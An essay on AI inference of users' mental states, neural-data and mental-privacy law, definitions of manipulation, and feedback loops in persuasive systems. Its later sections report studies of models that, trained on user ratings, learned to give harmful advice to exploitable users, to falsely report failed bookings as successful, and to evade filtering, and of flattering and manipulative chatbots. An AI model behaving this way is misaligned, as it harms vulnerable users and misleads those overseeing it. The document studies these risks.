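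Taken literally, the claim that a person is the "ultimate" interpreter of their own mind is too strong. People are often wrong about their own minds, as when their attention drifts without their noticing. Kim accepts this in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (2026) and states the aim as preventing either the person or the algorithm from settling the question. That position is more defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the person the "ultimate" interpreter, because it leaves the question open.

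One way to reconcile the two is to separate the question of what state a person is in from the question of who has the right to decide what is done about it. A patient may be mistaken about her illness and still be entitled to refuse treatment. Similarly, a user who says "I'm not anxious" may be wrong, but the assistant should normally stop treating her as anxious and should not store the label as a fact. Magee and colleagues make the related point that the legal right to correct personal data may matter more for faulty inferences than for raw measurements. A user may have no need to correct a recorded heart rate of 95 but may well need to correct the label "anxious".

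How much weight a person's own account of their mental state should get also depends on the state. The case for deference is clearest for intent. If a user says she wanted her essay corrected and not rewritten, her statement should be nearly decisive, partly because it settles what she now wants done. The case is weaker for fatigue, because a driver who says he is wide awake has no special claim to be right, and a mistake could endanger other people on the road. Confidence falls in between, since people know roughly how sure they feel but may express it badly.

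Kim has also tried to apply the principle in software that assigns a measurable penalty to overriding a person's own interpretation. In simulations, the safeguards cut the override score from 32.4% to 14.1%, which shows that the mechanism can work as designed. The planned study with 48 people had not yet taken place, so it is unknown whether real users would feel less overruled.

Telling people what software has inferred about them can change how they feel, so asking them afterwards may not show whether the inference was right. Suppose an assistant tells 100 students that they lack confidence, when only 50 of them do, and hearing this makes 20 of the others doubt themselves. A week later, 70 students report low confidence in a survey, and the company announces that its detector is 70% accurate. The detector was right about only 50 students, and the assistant caused the low confidence of the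 other 20.

Kim calls this "post-deployment criterion endogeneity", meaning that the prediction helped produce the evidence used to check it. The students may have become less confident, or they may have kept the same confidence but adopted the assistant's description of it. They may also have learned to talk the way the assistant expects, or a school that saw the label may have given them easier work.

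A correct prediction can also look wrong. Kim imagines a system that correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from social life, then helps them stay involved. Because the person doesn't withdraw, the prediction appears mistaken. A system that responds to the same prediction by suggesting fewer unfamiliar activities may help cause the withdrawal and so appear accurate. Scoring systems by whether their predictions come true can therefore rank the harmful one above the useful one.

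Researchers can separate these effects, at some expense. Kim suggests comparing predictions that nobody sees, predictions that people see but don't act on, and predictions that people act on. Whoever assesses the outcome should not have seen the prediction. Letting some users reject an interpretation would also help. If they move towards it less than users who can't reject it, the system caused some of the second group's agreement.

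Showing users what the software has inferred makes the process less one-sided because it lets them object, but it may also change the state that the software inferred. An assistant can reduce this problem by asking users how sure they are before it reveals its own estimate, so that at least one of their answers is not influenced by that estimate.

### Brain signals or inferred states

If people deserve protection from some inferences, lawmakers have to decide what should trigger it. They could protect a source of data, such as brain signals, or mental states themselves, however anyone finds out about them.

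Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment protects information based on its source, covering brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, the country's Supreme Court ordered a company to delete a consumer's neural data. Colorado, California and Montana have added neural data to their privacy laws, as Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report in *Mental privacy* (2025). They regard mental privacy as a distinct problem that goes beyond traditional data protection. The best argument for singling out the brain is that a person can stop typing or keep a straight face, but can't hold back brain activity while wearing a sensor. The boundary is also easy to draw, because people can agree on whether a device records brain signals.

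But the student's doubt is the same whether a headband or a microphone picks it up, and at present a microphone is more likely to. Ienca and Farahany object, as Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports, that the new laws cover raw neural data but miss what companies can infer by combining it with other digital data. The preamble to Colorado's law, for example, justifies protecting neural data because it can reveal mental states and emotions. Magee and colleagues, who include both Ienca and Farahany, point out that this is equally true of eye tracking, yet the law protects non-neural biological data only when someone uses it for identification. Technical safeguards for raw data have a similar gap. A headset can process eye movements on the device and still send the company an inference about what the wearer was thinking.

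Magee and colleagues therefore propose protecting *cognitive biometric data*, meaning neural data and other biometric or biosensor data that could be used to infer mental states. This is a large improvement on protecting brain signals alone, but it doesn't fully protect against the inference itself. They considered the wider term "mental data", which covers any data that can reveal a mental state, but preferred their own because its link to sensors gives a clearer legal standard. But the standard gives odd results for chatbots. If the student types "I think it's gravity, but I'm not sure", the rhythm of the keystrokes could count as cognitive biometric data, while the words, which reveal far more, would not. Magee and colleagues name social media interactions as a source of such inferences, yet their definition seems to exclude most of these interactions.

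The same question arose throughout the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. Ienca and Farahany both sat on the expert group that wrote the first version. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) used their term, "cognitive biometric data", and listed typing dynamics and voice analysis among the relevant technologies, alongside eye tracking and skin conductance. A plainer and broader term later replaced it. Feinholz (2026), in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, summarises a later draft as treating "non-neural data allowing mental states inferences" as sensitive personal data. A brochure from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions describes the adopted Recommendation's scope in nearly the same way.

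Read literally, the new phrase covers the student's typed sentence, because words allow inferences about mental states. It would also cover almost every email and diary. Governments probably did not mean to go so far, since the brochure's examples are eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance, which are all measured by sensors on or near the body. Some critics find even this narrower category too wide. The lawyer Kristen Mathews argues in Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* that "neural data" may lump too much together.

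Much of this difficulty comes from classifying data by what they *could* reveal. Two passages in the 2024 draft raised concerns about biometric data "when" someone uses them to infer mental states, but its definition covered data that "can" be used this way. The "when" standard is better suited to ordinary text such as email. An email in an inbox would need no special protection, but a company that ran software over it to estimate the writer's fatigue would have to justify doing so and protect the resulting estimate. The rule would need an exception for working out what a user is asking for, since no chatbot could function without that. Brain recordings could keep their extra protection from the moment of collection, because people have so little control over what the recordings reveal.

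UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology treats inferring a mental state as acceptable only with permission or another good reason. According to the UNESCO brochure, it asks governments to require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or processes data used to infer mental states, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. It also asks them to stop employers from using workers' data for purposes to which the workers have not agreed. The Recommendation is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*), so its effect depends on what each government enacts.

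## What separates manipulation from acceptable influence

A student who lets the study assistant estimate their confidence has not agreed to everything the company might do with the estimate. It is clearly acceptable to use the estimate to explain a point again, but not to pick the lie the student is most likely to believe. Uses between these two are harder to judge, and people who object to them usually call them manipulation. Philosophers have defined manipulation in several ways, and the same behaviour can be manipulative under one definition but not another.

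### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Suppose the company wants the student to buy the paid version. The assistant could use *rational persuasion*, which means giving people relevant facts and sound reasons and letting them judge for themselves. It might point out that the student keeps getting questions about friction wrong and that the paid version has two hundred more friction questions.

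In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein understands *coercion* as the use or threat of force. He allows a broader sense that includes an employer's threat to fire someone who won't work on Saturdays. In that sense, the company would coerce the student by threatening to delete a term's worth of notes the night before an exam. Coercion is usually open, since a threat works only if the person knows about it. *Deception* means intentionally causing a false belief, and it doesn't require a lie. Sunstein's examples include a seller who says an airline ticket costs "just $199" and leaves out fees that bring the total to $299.

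A *nudge* is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to lead people to better choices. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the healthier food at eye level, and an assistant nudges a student by listing the most useful exercises first.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Whether nudges are manipulative is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, when fewer patients might agree to it if they heard that 10% die. Her statement is true and she may want the best for the patient, but she is relying on people reacting differently to two descriptions of the same risk.

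In her defence, the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia compares her to a man on a packed subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Likewise, the assistant has to speak at some moment, but that doesn't entitle the company to choose the moment when the student is least able to think.

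### Four definitions of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The definition explains why people feel like puppets when they discover they have been manipulated. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open.

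Some manipulation seems to happen openly. Almost everyone notices a guilt trip, for example. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines an online marketer called Zaire who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children, and she knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, yet she begins to have doubts. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply that someone who knows about an influence either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it but doesn't, which means a bad reason has persuaded them. Neither description fits Zaire well, since nobody has threatened her or given her an argument.

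Klenk also points out that defining manipulation as hidden influence has an odd consequence. A sales trick stops being manipulation when the customer sees through it, although the seller has done the same thing. Policymakers might then conclude that they should educate the public and leave sellers alone.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. A person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone fall short of these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays.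 Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning lay-offs, because anxiety will make her easier to bully. The reminder may be true, but it is irrelevant to their decision.

Noggle judges influence by the ideals that the influencer accepts for the other person, a test he models on lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying, and an advertiser who sincerely believes that his appeal to fear is appropriate isn't manipulating, though he may be doing wrong in some other way. A company could therefore avoid the charge of manipulation by sincerely believing that its advertising is appropriate. The definition also makes manipulation hard to prove, as Noggle admits, because an observer would have to know what the influencer thought was appropriate.

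Noggle's original definition fits trickery better than pressure, because a person can nag or use emotional blackmail without misleading anyone. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) concedes that accounts based on trickery and accounts based on pressure each cover only some of the clear cases. Noggle has since proposed that both kinds of manipulation work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement.

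Klenk's own definition is about what the manipulator doesn't care about. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- (a) the influencer uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something; and
- (b) the influencer disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for it.

Klenk defines manipulation as "careless influence", in which someone tries to change what people do but doesn't choose the method in order to show them a reason for the change. If the designers of the meditation app Headspace send notifications because these show users a reason to be mindful, the notifications are not manipulative. They are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. By this definition, much ordinary selling is manipulative, and so are many of the ways parents get small children to dress. Klenk accepts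 this and replies that manipulation in his sense is often permissible.

In an earlier definition that Klenk quotes, Sunstein calls an action manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage or appeal sufficiently to a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". The definition allows for degrees and closely fits the worry about tired or confused users. However, applying it requires already having a view about how much reflection is sufficient in a given situation. A fire alarm, for example, engages hardly any reflection, but nobody calls it manipulative. Sunstein doubts that a single definition can cover every case.

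### Testing the definitions on the study assistant

Four versions of the study assistant illustrate the differences. The *silent tutor* detects the student's doubt about "gravity" and doesn't confirm the answer, so that the student will work out why it is right. It doesn't tell the student it is doing this. The *frank seller* tells the student that they are tired, that tired students buy more readily, and that it is therefore offering the paid version now. The *opportunist* waits until the student has got three questions wrong in a row, then truthfully mentions that the exam is nine days away and that the paid version includes mock exams. The *flatterer* praises mediocre answers because its training rewarded replies that users liked, although nobody at the company wanted it to flatter.

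| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent tutor | Yes, if the student couldn't easily discover the reason | No | No | No |
| Frank seller | No | Yes, if the company thinks the student has better reason not to buy | Yes, if the company cares only whether the offer sells | To some degree |
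| Opportunist | Yes, if the student can't tell why the message came then | Yes, if the company wants anxiety to distort the decision | Yes, if the company cares only whether the message sells | To a large degree |
| Flatterer | No, if hiding has to be deliberate | No | Only if the company was aiming at some effect on the student | Probably |

The silent tutor is a problem for the hidden-influence view. Students might guess that a tutor is holding back answers, since they know tutors sometimes do, but they couldn't easily discover that this assistant is responding to the pitch of their voice. The view therefore counts a respectable teaching method as manipulation. Noggle would call it a form of counselling, because the designers are trying to move the student towards a true and well-understood belief. By Klenk's definition it isn't manipulation, because it leads the student to the reasons.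 If the assistant withheld the answer just to keep the student at the desk for another twenty minutes, it would be manipulative, even if the designers thought practice was good for students.

The frank seller raises the opposite problem. Its announcement removes the secrecy, but the student is still tired and may be unable to make much use of the warning. Noggle counts open temptation as manipulative, as when Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he could turn the stones into bread. But if the company sincerely thinks the student has every reason to buy, it isn't tempting them away from anything, so its pitch doesn't count as manipulation under Noggle's definition.

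In the opportunist's case, everything the assistant tells the student is accurate and relevant to someone with an exam coming up. The timing is objectionable because it makes the facts influence the student more than they would if the student were calm. Hardly anyone would complain if the assistant had mentioned the same facts on a quiet Saturday morning.

For systems that respond to users' mental states, hiddenness is the least helpful of these tests, because it counts some good teaching as manipulation but not the open exploitation of a weakness. Sunstein's test comes closest to the actual worry, and Klenk's concerns how a company chooses its methods, which the company can control. But Klenk's definition covers so much harmless behaviour that meeting it doesn't show that an influence is wrong. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that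 applied ethics often needs no agreed definition, and that it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether it is objectionable.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done by how someone is influenced, from *outcome harm*, the damage done by what the person then believes or does. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

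How fairly an assistant influences someone does not determine whether the outcome is good. The opportunistic assistant might sell the student a set of mock exams that turns out to be exactly what they needed, but the student could still resent how it persuaded them. A fair process can also have a bad outcome, for example if the assistant persuades a rested student with honest reasons and the student then has no time to use what they bought.

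Susser and colleagues accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but they regard the harm to autonomy as deeper. People object to manipulation even when it is for their own good, which is one reason to agree that bad outcomes for the victim are not the only thing wrong with it.

The distinction is also useful in practice because a company testing an assistant before release can observe how it tries to influence people, but can't yet know what will happen to its users. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics as well as whether people change their minds. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

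### An argument against exploiting weak moments

The idea of process harm supports an argument against using people's mental states to influence them for someone else's benefit. It has three premises:

1. Influence that works by impairing or bypassing deliberation wrongs a person.
2. Influence chosen because a person's deliberation is weak at that moment works in this way.
3. A system that picks its timing and wording by a person's inferred state, for someone else's goal, chooses such influence.

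If all three premises are true, such a system wrongs the people it influences. But each premise faces a serious objection, and none is quite right as stated.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for the first premise. The Kantian reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. The welfarist reason may weaken as inference improves, since a system that has observed a student for a year might predict when the student works best more accurately than the student can. The Kantian reason would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the outsider's ignorance.

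Some non-rational influence seems acceptable, such as benevolent nudges. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets appeal to fear, yet few people think that they wrong smokers. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people free to choose and is often valuable, for instance in courtship. Shlomo Cohen, who defines manipulation broadly, says that it isn't typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to put one another at ease.

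Some of these examples don't really test the premise. A picture of a diseased lung draws attention to a real danger, so it may help people deliberate. A better test is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend probably does the right thing. But it would have been better to help her without manipulation if he could, which suggests that there was something wrong with his method, even though the danger to her outweighed it. In games and drama, where people expect trickery, there is no such wrong to outweigh.

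The first premise is therefore more plausible as a presumption. Influence that impairs or bypasses deliberation wrongs a person unless they have accepted that kind of influence, though a strong enough reason can still justify it. This presumption counts against the opportunist because the student hasn't agreed to this kind of selling, and selling a subscription doesn't justify it as a rescue might.

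The second premise seems to rule out good teaching. A teacher who explains a point when a student is confused also chooses a moment when the student's thinking is going badly, and a friend who offers to drive chooses a moment when the driver is exhausted, but neither is taking advantage of anyone. The premise needs a distinction between a weakness that makes help necessary and one that makes resistance less likely.

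One way to tell manipulation from acceptable influence is to ask whether the influencer would be happy for the person to wait until morning before deciding. A teacher would be happy for a tired student to go over an explanation again the next day, since it will make at least as much sense then. A seller who targets tired people would lose sales. An influence works through the person's weakness if it would be less likely to succeed once they had recovered. This test doesn't settle emergencies, in which nobody can wait until morning, but it does apply to most purchases.

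A further problem is that a company can choose a moment because someone is weak without the weakness affecting their decision. Detectors of fatigue are unreliable, so the assistant may approach a student who is wide awake and who buys the mock exams for good reasons. The company has then tried and failed to exploit the student, and whether it has manipulated them depends on whether manipulation has to succeed. Noggle and Klenk both define acting manipulatively by what the influencer attempts. People treat lying the same way, since a liar whom nobody believes has still lied. The second premise should therefore be about what the company is trying to do, because a bad detector shouldn't shield a company from criticism.

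The third premise is about systems that serve someone else's goal, so it doesn't cover an assistant that serves the user's own. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, because a company can describe almost anything as the student's goal. It might say that every student really wants more study time, when this student wants to pass with as little work as possible. Even when the goal is correct, the method may be objectionable. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating someone into achieving their own aim still fails to treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The case is different if the user has asked for the steering, as when a student tells the assistant to be strict about breaks.

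An assistant can also serve someone else's goal without exploiting anyone. Suppose the assistant tries its offer at many moments and learns that students buy most often when they are rested and have just understood something difficult. It is using their inferred state to sell to them, but at a time when they are probably deliberating at their best. The third premise, as it stands, is false of this assistant.

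Still, the company deserves no credit, because it respects its customers' judgement only while that is profitable. If it lets the assistant choose whichever moment sells best, the assistant will switch to tired students as soon as tired students buy more. This is close to what Klenk means by careless influence. The company could avoid it by deciding in advance that estimates of fatigue, confusion or distress may never affect when or how the assistant sells. The third premise holds for systems without such a restriction, in the sense that they will exploit weakness whenever that is profitable.

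With these changes, the argument still counts against the opportunist and the frank seller, but not against the silent tutor. It doesn't apply to the flatterer either, because nobody chose the flattery.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

If a company trains an assistant on users' ratings and users prefer praise, the assistant will tend to flatter them, even if nobody planned it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that ranking systems and the pursuit of engagement on social media can shape what people do without anyone intending harm. They suggest that an assistant's response style, memory and objectives could have similar effects. A student who hears every day that their answers are excellent may stop revising too early.

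Noggle's definition requires an intention to lead someone astray, so it can't apply here unless the assistant or somebody at the company has that intention. This requirement may be too strict even for people, so it may not be a good reason to reserve the word "manipulation" for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron's argument that wanting to get one's way and being reckless about how one does it can be enough. It also retells Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so.

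*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The definition does not require intention, because many people contribute to an AI system, from those who collect the data to those who deploy it, and a harmful effect may not be traceable to any one person's intention. This is a good reason to care about unintended influence, but the definition covers too much. Nobody is fully aware of how a teacher's choice of example affects their understanding, and a chatbot chooses an example in almost every explanation it gives.

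A more moderate view is that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert influence that resembles manipulation. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who has done wrong. Klenk's emphasis on carelessness gives a better answer if it applies to the company rather than the software. The flattering assistant may have no aims, but its makers wanted high ratings and took too little care over how it earned them.

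Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. In 2021, he argued that most intelligent machines couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons, so there was an obstacle in principle to their revealing reasons to anyone. That was a fair description of the software that selects social media posts. Language models now explain their recommendations and often give good reasons for them. Whether they *aim* to do so remains a philosophical question, but a company can train an assistant to give explanations that help users see the reasons for a choice, and can test whether they do.

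What the company knows greatly affects how much it is to blame. Suppose the company had no reason to expect the assistant to flatter students, and corrects the flattery as soon as tests reveal it. The students may have suffered outcome harm, since some stopped revising too early, but it would be harsh to accuse anyone of manipulating them. If the company finds the flattery and keeps it because students who hear praise renew their subscriptions, the assistant's messages stay the same, but the company is now using them to influence students and can no longer say that nobody intended that influence.

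## How inference and influence combine into a feedback loop

A *feedback loop* is a repeated cycle in which a system observes a user, estimates their state, acts on the estimate and observes the reaction. For example, when a company lets its assistant keep flattering users because flattery is profitable, users' reactions determine how the assistant behaves. Such a loop can influence people more than a single message could, and it can produce manipulation that nobody planned.

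### The thermostat and the customer

Engineers analyse feedback loops with control theory, which deals with automatically guiding a system towards a goal. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) applies it to people by analogy with a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off. In the analogy, a person takes the place of the house, cameras, microphones and other sensors replace the thermometer, and a generative AI system replaces the thermostat. The target temperature becomes an "influence objective" set by a paying sponsor, such as getting the person to enter a shop and buy a particular product.

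The opportunistic study assistant, which waits for a weak moment to sell the paid version, has all the parts of such a loop:

- **Observation:** the assistant records the student's words, pauses and pitch.
- **Estimated state:** it estimates that the student is tired and losing confidence.
- **Action:** it mentions the exam and offers the paid version.
- **Reaction:** the student says "maybe later" but asks about the price, which gives the assistant something new to observe.
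- **Goal:** the company has set the assistant to maximise sales, so a question about the price counts as progress.

At each step *t*, the assistant chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[R | x̂ₜ, a]

Here x̂ₜ is the estimate of the student's state, R is whatever the company wants more of, and the whole expression is the average R expected when the assistant takes action *a* with a student in that state. The formula describes a seller if R is revenue, or a tutor if R is the student's mark in next month's test.

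A system that maximises sales or time spent doesn't need a good theory of the student's mind if it can try something, measure whether it worked and try something else. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a house warm without any information about its walls or windows, because it keeps measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. But a thermostat stops heating when the room reaches 20 degrees, while a system that maximises sales or time spent has no target at which it stops.

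Rosenberg imagines a man who wants a new car and is sitting in a coffeehouse, wearing augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects to what he sees. While he looks away, the glasses add a couple at the next table, who chat about a car they have bought. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they talk about performance. If his attention fades when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject. He takes part in a sales conversation without speaking or knowing that it is one. Rosenberg argues that this is feasible but doesn't claim that any company has done it.

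He proposes banning real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive effect on a user. Such a ban would need careful wording, since a tutoring program also adjusts its influence to the student's reaction when it tries a new explanation after the first one fails.

### What a loop adds to a single message

A loop lets a seller choose the moment. Suppose, as an invented example, that students accept the assistant's offer 5% of the time normally and 20% of the time when they are tired, which is 10% of the time. A detector flags 70% of tired moments but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments, the results would be:

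| | Tired | Not tired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Sales if the assistant always makes the offer | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Moments the detector flags | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Sales if it makes the offer only when flagged | 14 | 4.5 | 18.5 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, yet the acceptance rate rises from 6.5% (65 of 1,000) to about 11.6% (18.5 of 160). The rate depends on how many of the students who see the offer are tired:

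acceptance rate = 5% + 15% × (share of offers made to tired students)

This share is 10% without the detector and 70/160, or about 44%, with it. Any detector that flags tired moments even slightly more often than other moments will raise the share.

But a higher rate doesn't always mean more profit. The company makes 65 sales by always making the offer and only 18.5 by waiting for a flag, so if offers cost nothing, it earns more by ignoring the detector. The detector raises profit when offers are limited or have a cost. If each sale earns $10 and each offer costs 80 cents because some annoyed students leave, constant offers lose $150 while flagged offers earn $57.

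The detector also raises tired students' share of purchases, from 31% when the offer is constant to 76% when it follows the flags. The company may not need a detector designed to find fatigue. If tired students type differently and buy more, software that learns which typing patterns tend to come before a sale will target them anyway.

A system can sometimes pick a useful moment to influence a user without inferring the user's state. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines companion apps whose chatbots respond to a user's goodbye with manipulative messages. The researchers considered that these messages might keep people talking out of curiosity, guilt or anger as well as enjoyment. An angry user who stays to complain is still using the app, so a system that maximises engagement would count the complaint as a success.

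A feedback loop also lets a system respond to resistance. Li and colleagues point out that a social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a reply to the user's latest objection. When a student explains why they don't want the paid version, the assistant can use that explanation to choose what to try next. If the price is the problem, it can offer instalments, and if the student sees no need for the product, it can bring up their recent mistakes.

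An honest salesperson also answers objections, and the student may learn something from the answers. The practice becomes objectionable when the system searches for whatever the student fails to resist, whether or not that is a good reason to buy. Rosenberg adds that a platform can record which tactics work on a person and reuse them through different characters. The person may think each character is a stranger, when the same system has been learning about them throughout.

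The effects of a loop can also accumulate across replies that would each look harmless to a reviewer. Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps confirming the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts, and the person finds it harder to consider alternatives.

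An assistant's replies can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Li and colleagues note that repetition can make an answer seem more credible, that a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and that details shared for separate purposes can reveal more when combined. They present their scenario as a risk to investigate and don't claim that it happens with every assistant.

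*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related argument from a theoretical model of advice. An adviser that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and its advice affects how quickly this happens. A check before launch may therefore find that no single answer can do much harm, but later use will change how much harm an answer can do.

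Suppose a student checks 80% of the assistant's answers at first, and each smooth exchange makes them 1% less likely to check the next answer. After sixty exchanges, they check only about 44%. Each exchange lowers the figure by less than one percentage point, so a test of single exchanges would probably miss the decline.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the messages of people who talked with chatbots often and at length. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, they lasted over 50% longer. It is hard to tell from these records whether the messages kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed prompted them. Either way, a company that trained a chatbot on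 its longest conversations would be giving it more of these messages to imitate.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a user's reactions can affect a chatbot's later behaviour. The chatbot can adapt to earlier messages in the same conversation, or retrieve details it stored in a previous one. A company can also retrain the model on users' reactions, which changes how it responds to everyone.

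Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such retraining might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. The scores came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, they rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

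The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the third, users were undecided about a risky act, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. In the fourth, users asked about politics, and it learned to agree with even extreme views.

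Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only a few exploitable users. They described these users to the model as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and the rest as independent. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

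The training method helps explain this result. Exploitable users gave harmful replies good ratings, while other users gave them bad ones. The model could therefore score highest by telling the two groups apart and treating them differently, even though nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people. Behaving well towards the majority did not lower its score, and the majority's ratings did not penalise harmful replies to the minority.

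Safety measures helped only partly. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original one. When 2% of users were exploitable, the harmful and original models scored the same, because such tests seldom include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

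When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But the result suggests that a company can't rule out manipulation just because it finds no hostile plan in the model's reasoning.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. The researchers admit that one setting was unrealistic, since users who chose the harmful act enjoyed it afterwards. They tested the 2% figure only in the therapy setting, where the model could identify exploitable users from a written description of their character, which is far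 easier than inferring a passing state such as fatigue from someone's typing. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are small and old by the standards of 2026.

Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

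A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened the part of that signal that kept flattery in check. The incident supports the claim that user ratings can accidentally push a model towards flattery, but not the more serious claim that the model will single out vulnerable people.

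Researchers are now trying to measure that targeting directly. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), for example, is about detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. Li and colleagues describe a fuller loop, in which flattery encourages users to disclose information that the assistant then exploits. They wrote in October 2026 that the studies they cite had not established that the whole loop occurs.

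### Who profits from the loop

Companies that sell advertising have an obvious reason to run such loops. In May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, that described how the company could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless" or needed a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the analysis was anonymous and aggregated, and that no one had used it to target advertisements. If that is true, Facebook had inferred teenagers' moods but had not used the results to influence them. Still, the document suggests that someone at the company expected an advertiser to be interested in those moods.

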